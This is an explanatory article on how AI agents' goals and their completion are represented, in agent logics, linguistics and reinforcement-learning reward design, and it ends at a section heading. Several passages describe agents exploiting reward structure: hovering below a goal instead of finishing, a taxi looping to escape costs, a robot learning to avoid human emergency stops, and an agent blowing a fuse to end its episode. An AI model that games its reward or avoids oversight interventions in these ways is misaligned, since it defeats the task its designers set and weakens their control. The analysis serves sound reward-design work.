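# When an AI Agent's Objective Counts as Completed: How Goals and Rewards Represent Time

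## What does it mean for a goal to be completed?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. A thermostat is a very simple agent, a self-driving car is a complicated one, and a language model that operates a computer for someone is a recent one. Whoever builds or instructs an agent has to specify a goal, but people rarely spell out whether the goal ever ends, what marks the end, and what should happen afterwards. Between people, common sense fills the gap. A neighbour who is asked to water the plants knows to stop once they have enough water. An agent may lack that common sense or misapply it, so the ending has to come from the specification or from training.

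Several fields have studied what it means for a goal to be completed. Linguists sort verbs by whether what they describe has a built-in end. Researchers who design logics and programming languages for agents have worked out when an agent may give up a goal. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the question becomes how to add up rewards over time.

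A small example is enough to show where the difficulties lie. An agent controls a pump that feeds a water tank. People draw water from the tank at irregular hours, a float gauge measures the level, and "full" means that the water stands at or above a mark a little below the brim. The owner might give the agent any one of these instructions:

- Fill the tank.
- Keep the tank full.
- Run the pump.
- Have the tank full at noon.

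### Four instructions, four kinds of goal

If the tank is empty early in the morning, the agent will behave much the same under each instruction, switching on the pump sooner or later. Once the water reaches the mark, its behavior depends on which instruction it was given.

*Fill the tank* is completed when the water reaches the mark. It is a reach goal, which is satisfied once a condition has become true, so it remains completed even if somebody drains the tank an hour later. *Keep the tank full* is a maintenance goal, which is to keep a condition true over time, so the agent's work has hardly begun when the water reaches the mark. *Run the pump* is a process goal, which is to carry on an activity that has no end point of its own. An agent that follows it literally goes on pumping while the tank overflows.

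*Have the tank full at noon* is a deadline goal, which means its condition must hold at a stated time. The agent may fill the tank at nine, let the level fall at ten and refill it at half past eleven, as long as the tank is full at noon. The agent fails if the tank is half empty at noon, even if it was full all morning. If the goal were to have the tank full *by* noon, filling it at nine would be enough, even if the level fell afterwards.

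A goal's completion condition is the fact that makes the goal count as achieved. It can be a fact about the world's current state, such as whether a tank is full, or about its history, such as whether the agent filled the tank this morning. If the tank is empty at three in the afternoon, the agent may still have filled it that morning, and we need a record of the morning to find out.

Temporal logic, the logic of statements whose truth changes over time, has symbols for some of these goals. If *full* stands for "the tank is full", ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always", the reach goal is ◇*full* and the maintenance goal is □*full*. Each symbol can be defined using the other. For example, □*full* is equivalent to ¬◇¬*full*, which means that the tank is never not full. The deadline goal also needs a clock, because it requires *full* at one particular time. The process goal can only be written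 as a formula about the pump, not the tank.

General descriptions of agents often include both reach and maintenance goals. Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, distinguishes achievement goals, which an agent discards once it has achieved them, from maintenance goals, which it keeps after an initial success. Keeping a room within a thermostat's range of acceptable temperatures is a maintenance goal. Molina also lists preferences to optimize, such as a wish for the shortest route. A preference ranks the options but doesn't define a point at which the agent has satisfied it. "Fill the tank with as little electricity as possible" combines an achievement goal, filling the tank, with a preference for ways of filling it that use less electricity.

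### Vendler's classes and the entailment test

Ordinary verbs already carry much of this information. In 1957 the philosopher Zeno Vendler sorted English verbs into four classes by how the things they describe unfold in time, and linguists still use his scheme.

| Class | Examples | Built-in end point? | Takes time? | On the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | know, love | no | yes | the tank is full |
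| Activity | run, drive | no | yes | the pump runs |
| Accomplishment | paint a picture, build a house | yes | yes | the agent fills the tank |
| Achievement | recognize, notice | yes | no | the water reaches the mark |

We can tell activities from accomplishments by checking whether the past progressive ("was running") implies the simple past ("ran"). *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (Ma and Miyao, 2026), which uses this contrast to test language models, illustrates it with a boy and a carpenter. Running is an activity, so if the boy was running in the park, then he ran in the park, even if hail drove him indoors after a minute. Building a gazebo is an accomplishment, so the carpenter could have been building one without ever having built it, since a storm may have destroyed it half-finished.

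The reason is that the two kinds of event divide into parts differently. Any stretch of running is also running, so a single minute of it makes "he ran" true. Linguists call this the sub-interval property. Building a gazebo lacks it, because someone can spend an hour building one without having built it. States have this property too, like activities such as running. LibreTexts' *Interactions between situation type (Aktionsart) and grammatical aspect* shows this with an example in the tradition of the linguist David Dowty: if Arnold was wearing a wig, then Arnold wore a wig.

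"The agent was running the pump" entails "the agent ran the pump", but "the agent was filling the tank" does not entail "the agent filled the tank", because the agent may have stopped before the tank was full. So if a log has the entry "filling tank" for every minute between nine and ten, we can't tell from the log whether the tank was ever full.

Dowty asked how it can be true that an agent *was filling* a tank that never became full, if filling a tank essentially involves the tank's becoming full. His answer, in Ma and Miyao's summary, uses what he called inertia worlds, the courses of events in which things proceed without interruption. "The agent was filling the tank" is true if the tank becomes full in all of those worlds. The actual world need not be one of them, because a fuse may blow before the tank is full. The progressive thus describes the outcome a process was heading toward,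 without settling whether that outcome occurred.

Reaching the goal also ends the event. *Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) describes accomplishments as sequences of stages that lead to a culmination, after which the same event cannot develop further. An agent that keeps pumping after the water reaches the mark is no longer filling the tank.

The verb alone doesn't determine what kind of goal an instruction describes. Parsons, in *The Progressive in English*, discusses what he calls the "category switch" problem, in which "run" describes a process but "run to the store" describes an event with an end. Similarly, "run the pump" is open-ended, while "run the pump until the tank is full" has an end point and fails the entailment test. An owner who gives the short instruction may well have meant the long one.

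Verb classes also match other kinds of goals only loosely. "Was keeping the tank full" entails "kept the tank full", at least for a while, so maintenance goals behave like activities and states. Vendler has no class for deadline goals, which require a state to hold by a set date.

The term "reach goal" avoids the confusion caused by the different uses of "achievement" and "accomplishment". For Vendler, an *achievement* is instantaneous, like noticing something, and an *accomplishment* is an extended process with an end point. Agent researchers call any goal to bring a condition about an "achievement goal", however long the work takes, so filling the tank is an accomplishment in Vendler's sense and an achievement goal in theirs. Van Valin's *Achievements and Accomplishments* notes that many later linguists have replaced Vendler's contrast between the momentary and the extended with Dowty's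 revision, in which an accomplishment must also involve causing something.

### The condition, the belief and the declaration

Whether the completion condition holds is a separate question from whether the agent believes it holds. Suppose the float gauge sticks at the low end. The agent can't tell when the tank is full, so it keeps pumping and the tank overflows. If the gauge sticks at the high end, the agent switches off the pump while the tank is still half empty. The agent's belief can also be wrong for subtler reasons than a faulty gauge.

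Declaring a task finished is different from finishing it or believing it is finished. A completion signal is the message or event by which an agent or its environment declares a task finished, rightly or wrongly. It may be a message from the agent to the owner ("tank full") or an event outside the agent, such as a timer that cuts the power after thirty minutes. The timer goes off whatever the water level is and whatever the agent believes. Conversely, an agent might fill the tank, correctly register that it is full, and never report it, leaving the owner waiting.

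Theories of intention put most of the weight on belief. The standard treatment is that of Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, a paper of 1990 that specifies how committed an agent is to a goal by stating when it may drop it. Its central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition. An agent has a persistent goal that a proposition φ be true if it meets three conditions:

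- It has chosen a future in which φ, false for now, comes true later.
- It believes that φ is false at present.
- It will not give up that choice until it believes either φ or □¬φ, in other words, either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

If φ is "the tank is full", the agent may drop the goal when it believes the tank is full, or when it believes the tank can't be filled, for instance because it has found a hole in the bottom. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff call this kind of rule single-minded commitment.

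The definition does not tie the belief to the actual water level. That link requires an extra assumption, which Cohen and Levesque call competence: the agent is never wrong when it believes φ. An objection by Munindar Singh shows that this assumption has surprisingly strong consequences. Suppose that no agent holds a goal forever, that the pump agent is competent about the tank, and that it does not come to believe the task impossible before it drops the goal. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and the only permitted ground left is the belief that the tank is full. By competence, that belief is true. So the tank becomes full, and the argument never assumes that anyone switches on the pump. Creel and colleagues accept that the original theory implies too much here, and they add an assumption that agents do not procrastinate forever. A committed agent must at some point form a definite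 plan, unless it comes to believe the goal impossible.

Singh also found that an agent in this theory cannot intentionally perform the same type of action twice in a row. An intention to act is a persistent goal to have done the action, and a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that its object is not yet true. But an agent that has just run the pump for a minute believes it has done so. Creel and colleagues answer that each repetition aims at a different result. A lumberjack who swings the axe again wants a deeper cut. On their account, the second minute of pumping is intentional because it should raise the water from, say, five tenths to six. This is sensible for a tank, but it leaves little room for a pure process goal, because "run the pump" becomes a series of small reach goals.

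GOAL, a programming language for agents, automatically drops a goal once the agent believes it has been achieved. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced the language in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* because earlier agent languages represented goals as plans or sequences of actions (goals-to-do), whereas logicians had been writing about states of affairs to bring about (goals-to-be). A GOAL agent keeps one database of beliefs and one of goals, and no goal may follow from the beliefs. The language's logic expresses this constraint as the axiom Bφ → ¬Gφ, which means that if the agent believes φ, then φ is not among its goals. After every action, the system updates the beliefs and then deletes each goal that the new beliefs entail. An attempt to adopt a goal that the agent already believes achieved fails.

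The constraint is slightly weaker than Cohen and Levesque's. If the gauge fails and the agent has no idea how much water is in the tank, it can still have the goal of filling it under GOAL, which only requires that the agent *not believe* the tank is full. Cohen and Levesque's definition requires that the agent *believe the tank is not full*, so an agent that is unsure does not meet the condition, even if its underlying choice to have the tank full stays in place.

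GOAL's default is stricter in another respect. Under what De Boer and colleagues call blind commitment, an agent drops a goal if and only if it believes it has achieved it. An agent with a holed tank therefore keeps its goal indefinitely, even though the goal is impossible, unless the programmer has written a rule that removes it with an explicit "drop" action. Practical systems need such rules for other reasons too. Molina points out that an agent may have to abandon a goal that has become irrelevant, as when a delivery robot learns that nobody needs the package any more. So a goal's disappearance from an agent's list does not by itself show that the goal was achieved.

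Completing a goal does not end the program either. The paper's worked example is a shopping agent whose rules each apply only if buying a book is among its goals and it holds a certain belief, such as that it is on the book's web page or that the book is in its cart. When the agent believes that it has bought the books, the goal vanishes and no rule applies any longer. However, the formal semantics define every run as an infinite sequence, so the system keeps scheduling actions, but none can execute and the state stays the same. The agent also does not report that it has finished. A designer who wants the run to end, or the customer to be notified, has to add that separately.

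### Maintenance goals, reactive and proactive

Once a GOAL agent has deleted "the tank is full" from its goals, the goal stays deleted even if the water drops ten minutes later, unless a new "adopt" action adds it again. That is right for *fill the tank* but wrong for *keep the tank full*.

*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) shows that the repair can be small. In its logic, an agent ordinarily drops a goal permanently once it is true. In a variant for maintenance goals, a satisfied goal becomes inactive and becomes active again whenever its condition fails. Yadav and Sardina's example is a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold and refuels when the level falls below it. They call such a goal reactive. A *proactive* maintenance goal requires the agent to foresee the violation and avoid it. The reactive pump agent starts the pump only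 after the water sinks below the mark, while the proactive one has learned that the household uses a lot of water at seven and pumps a little above the mark at half past six.

The reactive agent acts only after the tank is no longer full, so each time it acts, it has already failed to satisfy □*full*. It can achieve only the weaker property that whenever the tank is not full, it eventually becomes full again. The difference is trivial for a domestic water tank but might be critical for one that cools a furnace. Yet Yadav and Sardina report that almost all agent platforms of the time handled only the reactive kind, as a compromise between what a programmer can express and what a computer can check.

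The compromise does make verification faster. Yadav and Sardina's algorithm for verifying what agents can bring about takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals when the goals are ordinary reach goals, but only polynomial time when they are reactive maintenance goals. The definitions suggest that this is because reach goals require memory. Whether a reach goal is still open depends on whether its condition has *ever* been true, so the model must record past successes for every combination of goals. A reactive maintenance goal needs no such record because whether it is active depends only on the present state. The results assume that the agents observe everything, so their beliefs about a goal's condition match the world and the goal disappears when the condition is actually true.

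### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In all these systems, a programmer writes the goal as a sentence. A reinforcement learner instead receives numerical rewards, without the sentence the designer had in mind, if there was one.

The *state* is the situation at one step: the water level, whether the pump is on, and, for the noon instruction, the time of day. An *action* is what the agent can choose at that step, here running the pump or leaving it off for the next minute. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, a single number. To express *fill the tank*, the designer might give a reward of 1 in the minute when the water first reaches the mark and 0 in every other minute. The *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that the agent uses to pick its next action, such as "pump on below the mark, off otherwise."

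The agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Suppose the pump raises the water a tenth of the way to the mark each minute, nobody draws any, and γ is 0.9. A policy that starts pumping at once from an empty tank gets its reward of 1 with the tenth action, so its initial return is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A policy that waits five minutes first has an initial return of 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return, so it favors the policy that starts at once, even though the reward itself doesn't depend on how soon the water reaches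 the mark.

The other instructions correspond to different rewards. For *keep the tank full*, the agent gets a reward of 1 for *every* minute the tank is full. If the water stays at the mark after reaching it and the run never ends, the prompt policy's return is 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁰ + …, or about 3.9. For *run the pump*, the agent gets a reward for every minute the pump is on. For the deadline goal, the reward depends only on the water level at twelve o'clock.

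An *episode* is one stretch of interaction, from a start to an end or a reset, over which the rewards add up. For the tank, it might begin at six in the morning with the tank empty and end when the water reaches the mark, at noon, or whenever the designer drains the simulated tank and starts again. The choice of start and end determines which rewards can enter the sum. Ending the episode also stops the agent's pursuit of the goal, whereas in GOAL the goal is removed once the agent believes it has been achieved. A policy itself contains no list of goals and no rule for deleting them. It assigns an action to every state, including a full tank, so if the episode continues after the tank is full, what the pump does next depends on what the agent has learned to do in that state.

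## How does a reinforcement learner represent the end of a task?

A policy can't by itself mark the end of *fill the tank*, so the end has to be represented in the return. A task is over when nothing that happens later can change the return. Designers can bring this about in several ways, some of which suit reach goals, while others only make sense for goals that never end.

### Terminal and absorbing states

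The most direct device is a terminal state, in which the episode ends. For *fill the tank*, the designer makes "water at the mark" terminal. If the agent gets there with its nth action, the return from the start is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

and there are no further terms. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, also calls this an absorbing state, meaning a state that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0. Formally, then, the episode never stops. The agent stays in the absorbing state for ever and collects zeros, which leave the return unchanged. The advantage of this fiction is that one infinite sum covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't.

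The absorbing state is a bookkeeping device. Every reward after the agent enters it is zero, so nothing that later happens to the real tank can affect the return. This suits a reach goal but would be wrong for *keep the tank full*, because the agent would stop earning rewards just when it had to start keeping the tank full. Whether the best policy leads to an absorbing state at all depends on the rewards in the other states, which the next section discusses.

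### Horizons, discounts and averages

The designer can also end the episode after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The return has the same form as before, except that n is now the number of steps left in the episode rather than the number the agent needs to finish the task. Since the sum is finite, γ can be 1.

A fixed horizon suits the deadline goal. If the episode starts at six in the morning, noon is 360 one-minute steps away, and only the last step carries a reward. The pump needs ten minutes to fill an empty tank, so an agent with an empty tank can still succeed at 11:45 but not at 11:55. The water level is the same in both cases, so to choose well, the agent has to know how much time is left.

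A task without a horizon has an infinite sum of rewards, and discounting keeps that sum finite. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step for ever and γ is 0.99, the return is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Murphy also interprets the discount factor γ as a probability. Suppose the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The agent then collects its third reward only if the interaction continues past the first two steps. This has probability γ², which is also the weight of the third reward in the discounted sum. If γ = 0.99 and each step lasts a minute, the agent should act as if the interaction had a 1% chance of ending each minute and would last 100 minutes on average.

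*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses this reading as a proof technique. At every step, the agent returns to the start with probability 1 − γ. On average, a stretch between resets lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps and earns a total reward equal to the discounted value, so the long-run reward per step is (1 − γ) times that value. In the example above, this is 0.01 × 100, or 1 per step, as expected.

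This imaginary ending is just as likely before the tank is full as after. A discount limits how much distant rewards count, but a constant discount can't represent when the task is complete.

For tasks that never end, the designer can drop the discount and use the average reward:

average = the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n as n grows without bound.

*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) gives two reasons for using average reward. The total reward in an endless task has no bound, and researchers who train agents on a discounted sum mostly judge them by total or average reward. For *keep the tank full*, with a reward of 1 for each minute the tank is full, the average is the fraction of time that it is full, which is close to what the owner cares about.

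However, the average reward ignores any finite delay. A policy that leaves the tank empty for a week and then keeps it full forever has an average of 1, the same as a policy that starts pumping at once. The average also can't represent a one-off reach goal. *Fill the tank* gives a single reward of 1, so in an endless run the average is 0 whether or not the agent ever fills the tank.

Many researchers approximate average reward by using a discount factor γ close to 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) trains agents with discounted algorithms but scores them by average reward, on the grounds that when γ is close enough to 1, any policy that is best for the discounted sum is also best for the average. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that pushing γ toward 1 slows learning and may make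 it unstable, and that it is better to optimize the average directly.

### Putting the ending on a transition

White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to describe tasks that end and tasks that don't with the same formula and no absorbing state. Instead of a single γ, every transition has its own discount γ(s, a, s′), which depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The return becomes

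G = r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

where γ₁ is the discount on the first transition, γ₂ the discount on the second, and so on. If every discount is 0.99, this is the ordinary discounted sum. If one of them is 0, every later term disappears, because each later product contains that zero. To end a task, the designer sets the discount on the completing transition to 0. The agent can then move straight on to the start of the next attempt, and nothing it earns there counts toward the attempt it has just finished.

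White illustrates this with three states in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and two actions, left and right. Each step has a reward of −1. Going right from s₃ completes the task and takes the agent back to s₁. She sets γ(s₃, right, s₁) to 0 and every other discount to 1. Going right from s₃ then has a value of −1, which is correct because only one step of the task remains. An agent that starts in s₁ and always goes right has a return of −3.

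Earlier work attached discounts to states, so that a zero applies whenever the agent enters a particular state. White's chain has two plausible places for that zero, and neither works:

- **Zero on s₃.** Going right from s₂ is now worth −1, although the agent still needs another step to finish and the true figure is −2. Going right from s₃ no longer ends anything, so the costs of the next attempt leak into this one.
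- **Zero on s₁.** Going right from s₃ is correctly worth −1. But going left from s₂ also leads into s₁, so it too is worth −1, as if retreating completed the task. In fact, an agent that goes left from s₂ and then heads straight for the end pays 4.

Placing the zero on s₁ sends the learner the wrong way. At s₂, going left appears to give a return of −1 and going right a return of −2, so the learner will go left, back to s₁.

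White found the same failure in a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. She assigned a discount of zero to the state "at the pickup point with the passenger aboard". The taxi picked up the passenger, then kept leaving the pickup point and coming back indefinitely, because each time it came back, the zero cut off all the costs of the journey ahead.

The tank has the same structure if the simulator drains it after each success. The agent reaches "empty" when it completes the task, but also when the household uses all the water. A zero attached to "empty" would apply in both cases, because they differ only in the transition that led there.

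White acknowledges that, despite her objection, state-based discounts work if the designer inserts an additional, hypothetical state into each transition, and she proves that this always gives the same values. But a model with n states and |A| actions can grow to |A|n² + n states, or 21 for the three-state chain.

The taxi example also shows a side effect of ending a task with a discount of 0. When White used that discount on the pickup transition, the taxi took the route with the fewest turns up to the pickup, then had to make heavily penalized turns with the passenger aboard. Its total reward was −8. With a discount of 0.1 on that transition, which she calls soft termination, some of the later penalty still counted, so the taxi approached the passenger from a better direction and its total reward was −7.7. The gain is small and comes from one toy problem, but the mechanism is general, because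 a discount of 0 removes the learner's incentive to finish a task in a state that suits whatever comes next.

White notes that a constant γ can't change the choice of policy in this way. If we weight states by how often a policy visits them in the long run, a constant γ just multiplies the average reward by 1/(1 − γ).

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety constraints. It multiplies the discount by a continuation factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the agent's violations get worse. Rewards after a violation count for less, but the simulation continues without a reset.

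### Termination and truncation

All these endings are part of the task, but many training episodes stop only because the designer wants to start again. Someone training an agent to keep the tank full might reset the simulated tank to a random level every 100 minutes so that the agent practices from many starting points. Stopping an episode while the task is still going is called truncation, and ending it because the task is over is called termination.

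The difference matters because of how most agents learn. They maintain an estimate V(s) of the *value* of each state, which is the expected return from that state on. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the old state toward a target y. It usually builds the target from the reward it has just received and its own estimate for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. The target depends on why the episode stopped:

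| What happened at this step | Update target |
|---|---|
| The episode continues | y = r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | y = r |
| Truncation | y = r + γV(s′) |

Suppose the tank stays full, the reward is 1 per minute, and γ is 0.99. The state then has a value of 100. When the time limit cuts the episode off, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but if the software records the time-out as a termination, the target is 1.

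One bad target per episode may not sound like much. But an agent that can't see the clock can't tell the last minute from any other minute with a full tank, so its estimate settles on an average of the right and wrong targets. If the tank is full throughout a 100-minute episode, one update in a hundred omits the future, and the estimate has to satisfy

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which makes V about 50. A single mislabeled minute in a hundred halves the value of a full tank. With episodes of 1,000 minutes, the estimate is about 91. In effect, the mislabeled time limit adds a second chance of ending to the one already implied by the discount.

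*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field. It explains that treating truncation as termination wrongly sets the value of future rewards to zero, which corrupts every update near an episode boundary.

As an alternative to bootstrapping, *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) runs episodes past their nominal limit until the omitted rewards can add little to the return. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, stopping at the limit can omit discounted rewards worth up to 100. Running 459 more steps reduces that maximum to just under 1.

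The designer has to decide which events count as terminations, because the equations don't determine this. If a collision ends the episode for a self-driving car, as in the standard setup that *ReBound* (2026) describes, the learned value covers only the rewards up to the first collision.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats an emergency stop as a truncation, so the episode ends but the next state still enters the update. In its example, an expert supervised a robot during fine-tuning and could trigger the stop. The obvious choice was to treat each stop as a termination, but the learner then avoided stops above all else, and its success rate at the actual task collapsed. This happened even though the fine-tuning reward was always zero, because a termination cut the learner off from everything it could have earned afterwards. Developers of language models face a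 related choice when a response reaches its length limit during training.

### Experiments with time limits

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, by Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), drew attention to the problem. At the time, popular benchmark environments had built-in time limits, and learning algorithms treated them as ordinary terminations. Pardo and colleagues argued that if the limit is part of the task, the agent should see the remaining time, and that otherwise the learner should bootstrap from the last state, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

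A problem with only two states shows why an agent needs to know the time. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it gets a reward of -1 at every further step there. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent that can't see the time can't learn this policy, and the best it can do is never jump.

A small grid shows how all three treatments differ. It has one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, each move costs 1, and episodes last at most three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents on it:

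- The standard agent, which treated time-outs as terminations and saw no clock, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.
- The agent that saw the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it and otherwise stayed put.
- The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always went for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy if there is no time limit.

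The standard agent's policy was best for neither version of the task.

Pardo and colleagues then tested larger problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. They ran PPO with and without the remaining time as an extra input on 19 simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds for each version. Adding the remaining time improved performance and stability on many of the tasks. The improvement was largest with γ = 1, where standard PPO often diverged. One task rewards a one-legged robot for hopping forward. Given the remaining time and a limit of 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is a good policy if the task really ends at step 300, but the robot would fall over immediately afterwards.

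In tests of partial-episode bootstrapping, agents trained on short episodes and were evaluated on much longer ones. Hopping and walking robots trained on episodes of 300 steps and were evaluated on episodes of up to a million. They did significantly better with bootstrapping than with standard PPO. In another task, the agent had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach a single target, and the evaluation lasted 1,000. The agent with bootstrapping did far better.

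The correction also explained an earlier puzzle about experience replay, in which a learner stores past steps and reuses them. Other researchers had found that a large store could badly slow down learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the slowdown on a grid with a limit of 200 steps. When they added bootstrapping at time-outs, the size of the store made almost no difference.

These experiments all use toy problems and simulated robots, and Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that agents without a clock often do reasonably well. The time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, or an observation such as the distance covered may indicate how much time has passed. But the bootstrapping result does not depend on PPO. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) tested it with a different algorithm and physics simulator and also found significant improvements, especially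 for robots that tend to stay upright until the time limit.

Designers can't avoid the issue just by removing time limits from training. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) investigates why soft actor-critic, another popular algorithm, performs poorly without the resets they trigger. Regular resets expose an agent to more varied situations, so time limits are useful as long as the learner doesn't treat reaching one as the end of the task.

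### How current software marks the end

Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments, has separate signals for termination and truncation, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate. The paper *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) defines termination as an ending that depends on the agent's state, usually success or failure, and truncation as one that depends on time. By default, Gymnasium wraps environments in a time limit that truncates the episode when it is reached.

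Towers and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a car that has to complete a set number of laps as quickly as possible. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent should optimize for exactly that many laps. It doesn't matter if the car would crash just after the finish line, because that part never happens. If the end is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as if the race continued, so it is a little slower over the laps that count but approaches the finish more safely and sustainably.

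So the choice of signal changes what the agent learns to do before the end. Checking whether a state or the clock ended the episode is only a rule of thumb for choosing the signal. For the task *have the tank full at noon*, the clock ends the episode, but the task really is over, so the designer should include the time in the state and report a termination. If the default time limit ends the episode instead, the agent will learn to value water in the tank after noon, which the owner never asked for.

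A learner with the right signal may still bootstrap from the wrong state. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which concerns legged robots, points out that after a time-out the simulator by default provides the state *after* the reset. In the tank example, a learner that used this state would add the value of a freshly drained tank instead of the full one it had a moment earlier. The learner should store the state just before the reset and recompute that state's value whenever it reuses the step, because its estimates and policy keep changing during training. Some libraries now build in the distinction between termination and truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a collection of fast routines for reinforcement learning, uses a value of zero after a termination and a supplied continuation value after a truncation.

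*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes termination an explicit output of the environment step. The step function takes a state and returns either a reward and the next state, or only a termination signal. The rewards form a list that ends at termination, so the theory needs no absorbing state that gives zero reward forever.

This matters when the objective isn't a sum, because adding zeros doesn't change a sum but can change a minimum or a maximum. Suppose the owner cares about the lowest water level of the day, and the readings are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the minimum is 0.7. If an absorbing state adds a string of zeros, the minimum becomes zero, as if the tank had run dry. Tang and colleagues instead give each objective its own starting value for an empty list of rewards: 0 for a sum, +∞ for a minimum and −∞ for a maximum. These values don't affect the result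 once the list contains at least one reward.

The designer still has to specify which states the step function treats as terminal. If the check for those states uses the float gauge, a stuck gauge can trigger the termination signal too early.

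## When does the reward for a task discourage finishing it?

When an episode ends, the agent loses every reward it could still have earned. This doesn't change its total reward if the later rewards would have been zero. If they would have been positive, the agent has a reason not to finish, even when the designer has marked the right transition as the end and the software handles it correctly.

### Paying for an event or for a state

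A reward of 1 in the minute when the water first reaches the mark is a reward for an event. The event happens at most once per episode, so the agent can't gain by prolonging or repeating it. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it may take a long time to fill the tank even once, and it gets no feedback until it does. Designers therefore often add rewards for being close to the goal or moving toward it, which researchers call reward shaping.

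Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for every minute the water stands just below the mark, and 10 for filling the tank, which ends the episode. Once the water is just below the mark, the agent can keep it there by switching the pump on and off. If it fills the tank now, its return is 10. If it keeps the water just below the mark forever, its discounted return is 1/(1 − γ). Finishing is better only if that is less than 10, so γ must be below 0.9.

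| Discount factor γ | Return from finishing now | Return from hovering for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1,000 |

The agent could also hover for k minutes and then finish. Its return would be (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + 10γᵏ, which is a weighted average of the two returns in the table. The longer the agent hovers, the more weight falls on hovering. So if γ is above 0.9, hovering for another minute always increases the return, and finishing is never the best choice. If the agent can see a time limit, finishing can become the best choice near the end. With 100 minutes left and γ = 1, the best policy is to hover for 99 minutes and fill the tank in the last one, for a return of 109.

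A bigger bonus would help, but the size needed depends on γ. The bonus must exceed 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Designers often adjust γ to make learning faster or more stable, and here that change could result in an agent that no longer fills tanks.

The problem arises because the agent earns a reward each minute and finishing ends the episode. If the episode continued after the tank was full and the agent kept earning 1 per minute, finishing would return 10 + γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 more than hovering for any γ.

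### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless task, adding the same number c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. It raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ).

In an episode of n steps, the added amount is c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. If the agent can influence how long the episode lasts, the constant pays it for making the episode longer or shorter. Here is the hovering example again, with γ = 0.99:

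| Added to every reward | Finishing now | Hovering for ever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11 | 200 | hover |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | hover |
| −1 | 9 | 0 | finish |
| −2 | 8 | −100 | finish |

Designers deliberately add a constant reward to each step. A positive constant, called a survival bonus, suits a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls over. A negative constant, called a step penalty, suits a task that the agent should finish quickly.

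A step penalty can discourage an agent from finishing its task if the agent can end the episode another way. Suppose filling an empty tank takes ten minutes and earns a bonus of 10, γ is 1, and the agent can also end the episode in its first minute by blowing a fuse. With a penalty of 1 per minute, filling the tank returns 0 and blowing the fuse returns −1, so the agent fills the tank. If a designer doubles the penalty to make the agent work faster, filling the tank returns −10 and blowing the fuse returns −2, so the agent blows the fuse.

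Both effects occur because the reward is zero after an episode ends. This makes ending the episode attractive when the other rewards are negative and unattractive when they are positive. If the designer also added c to the reward of the absorbing state, every return would shift by c/(1 − γ), as in an endless task, and the ranking of policies would stay the same.

### Survival bonuses that nobody intended

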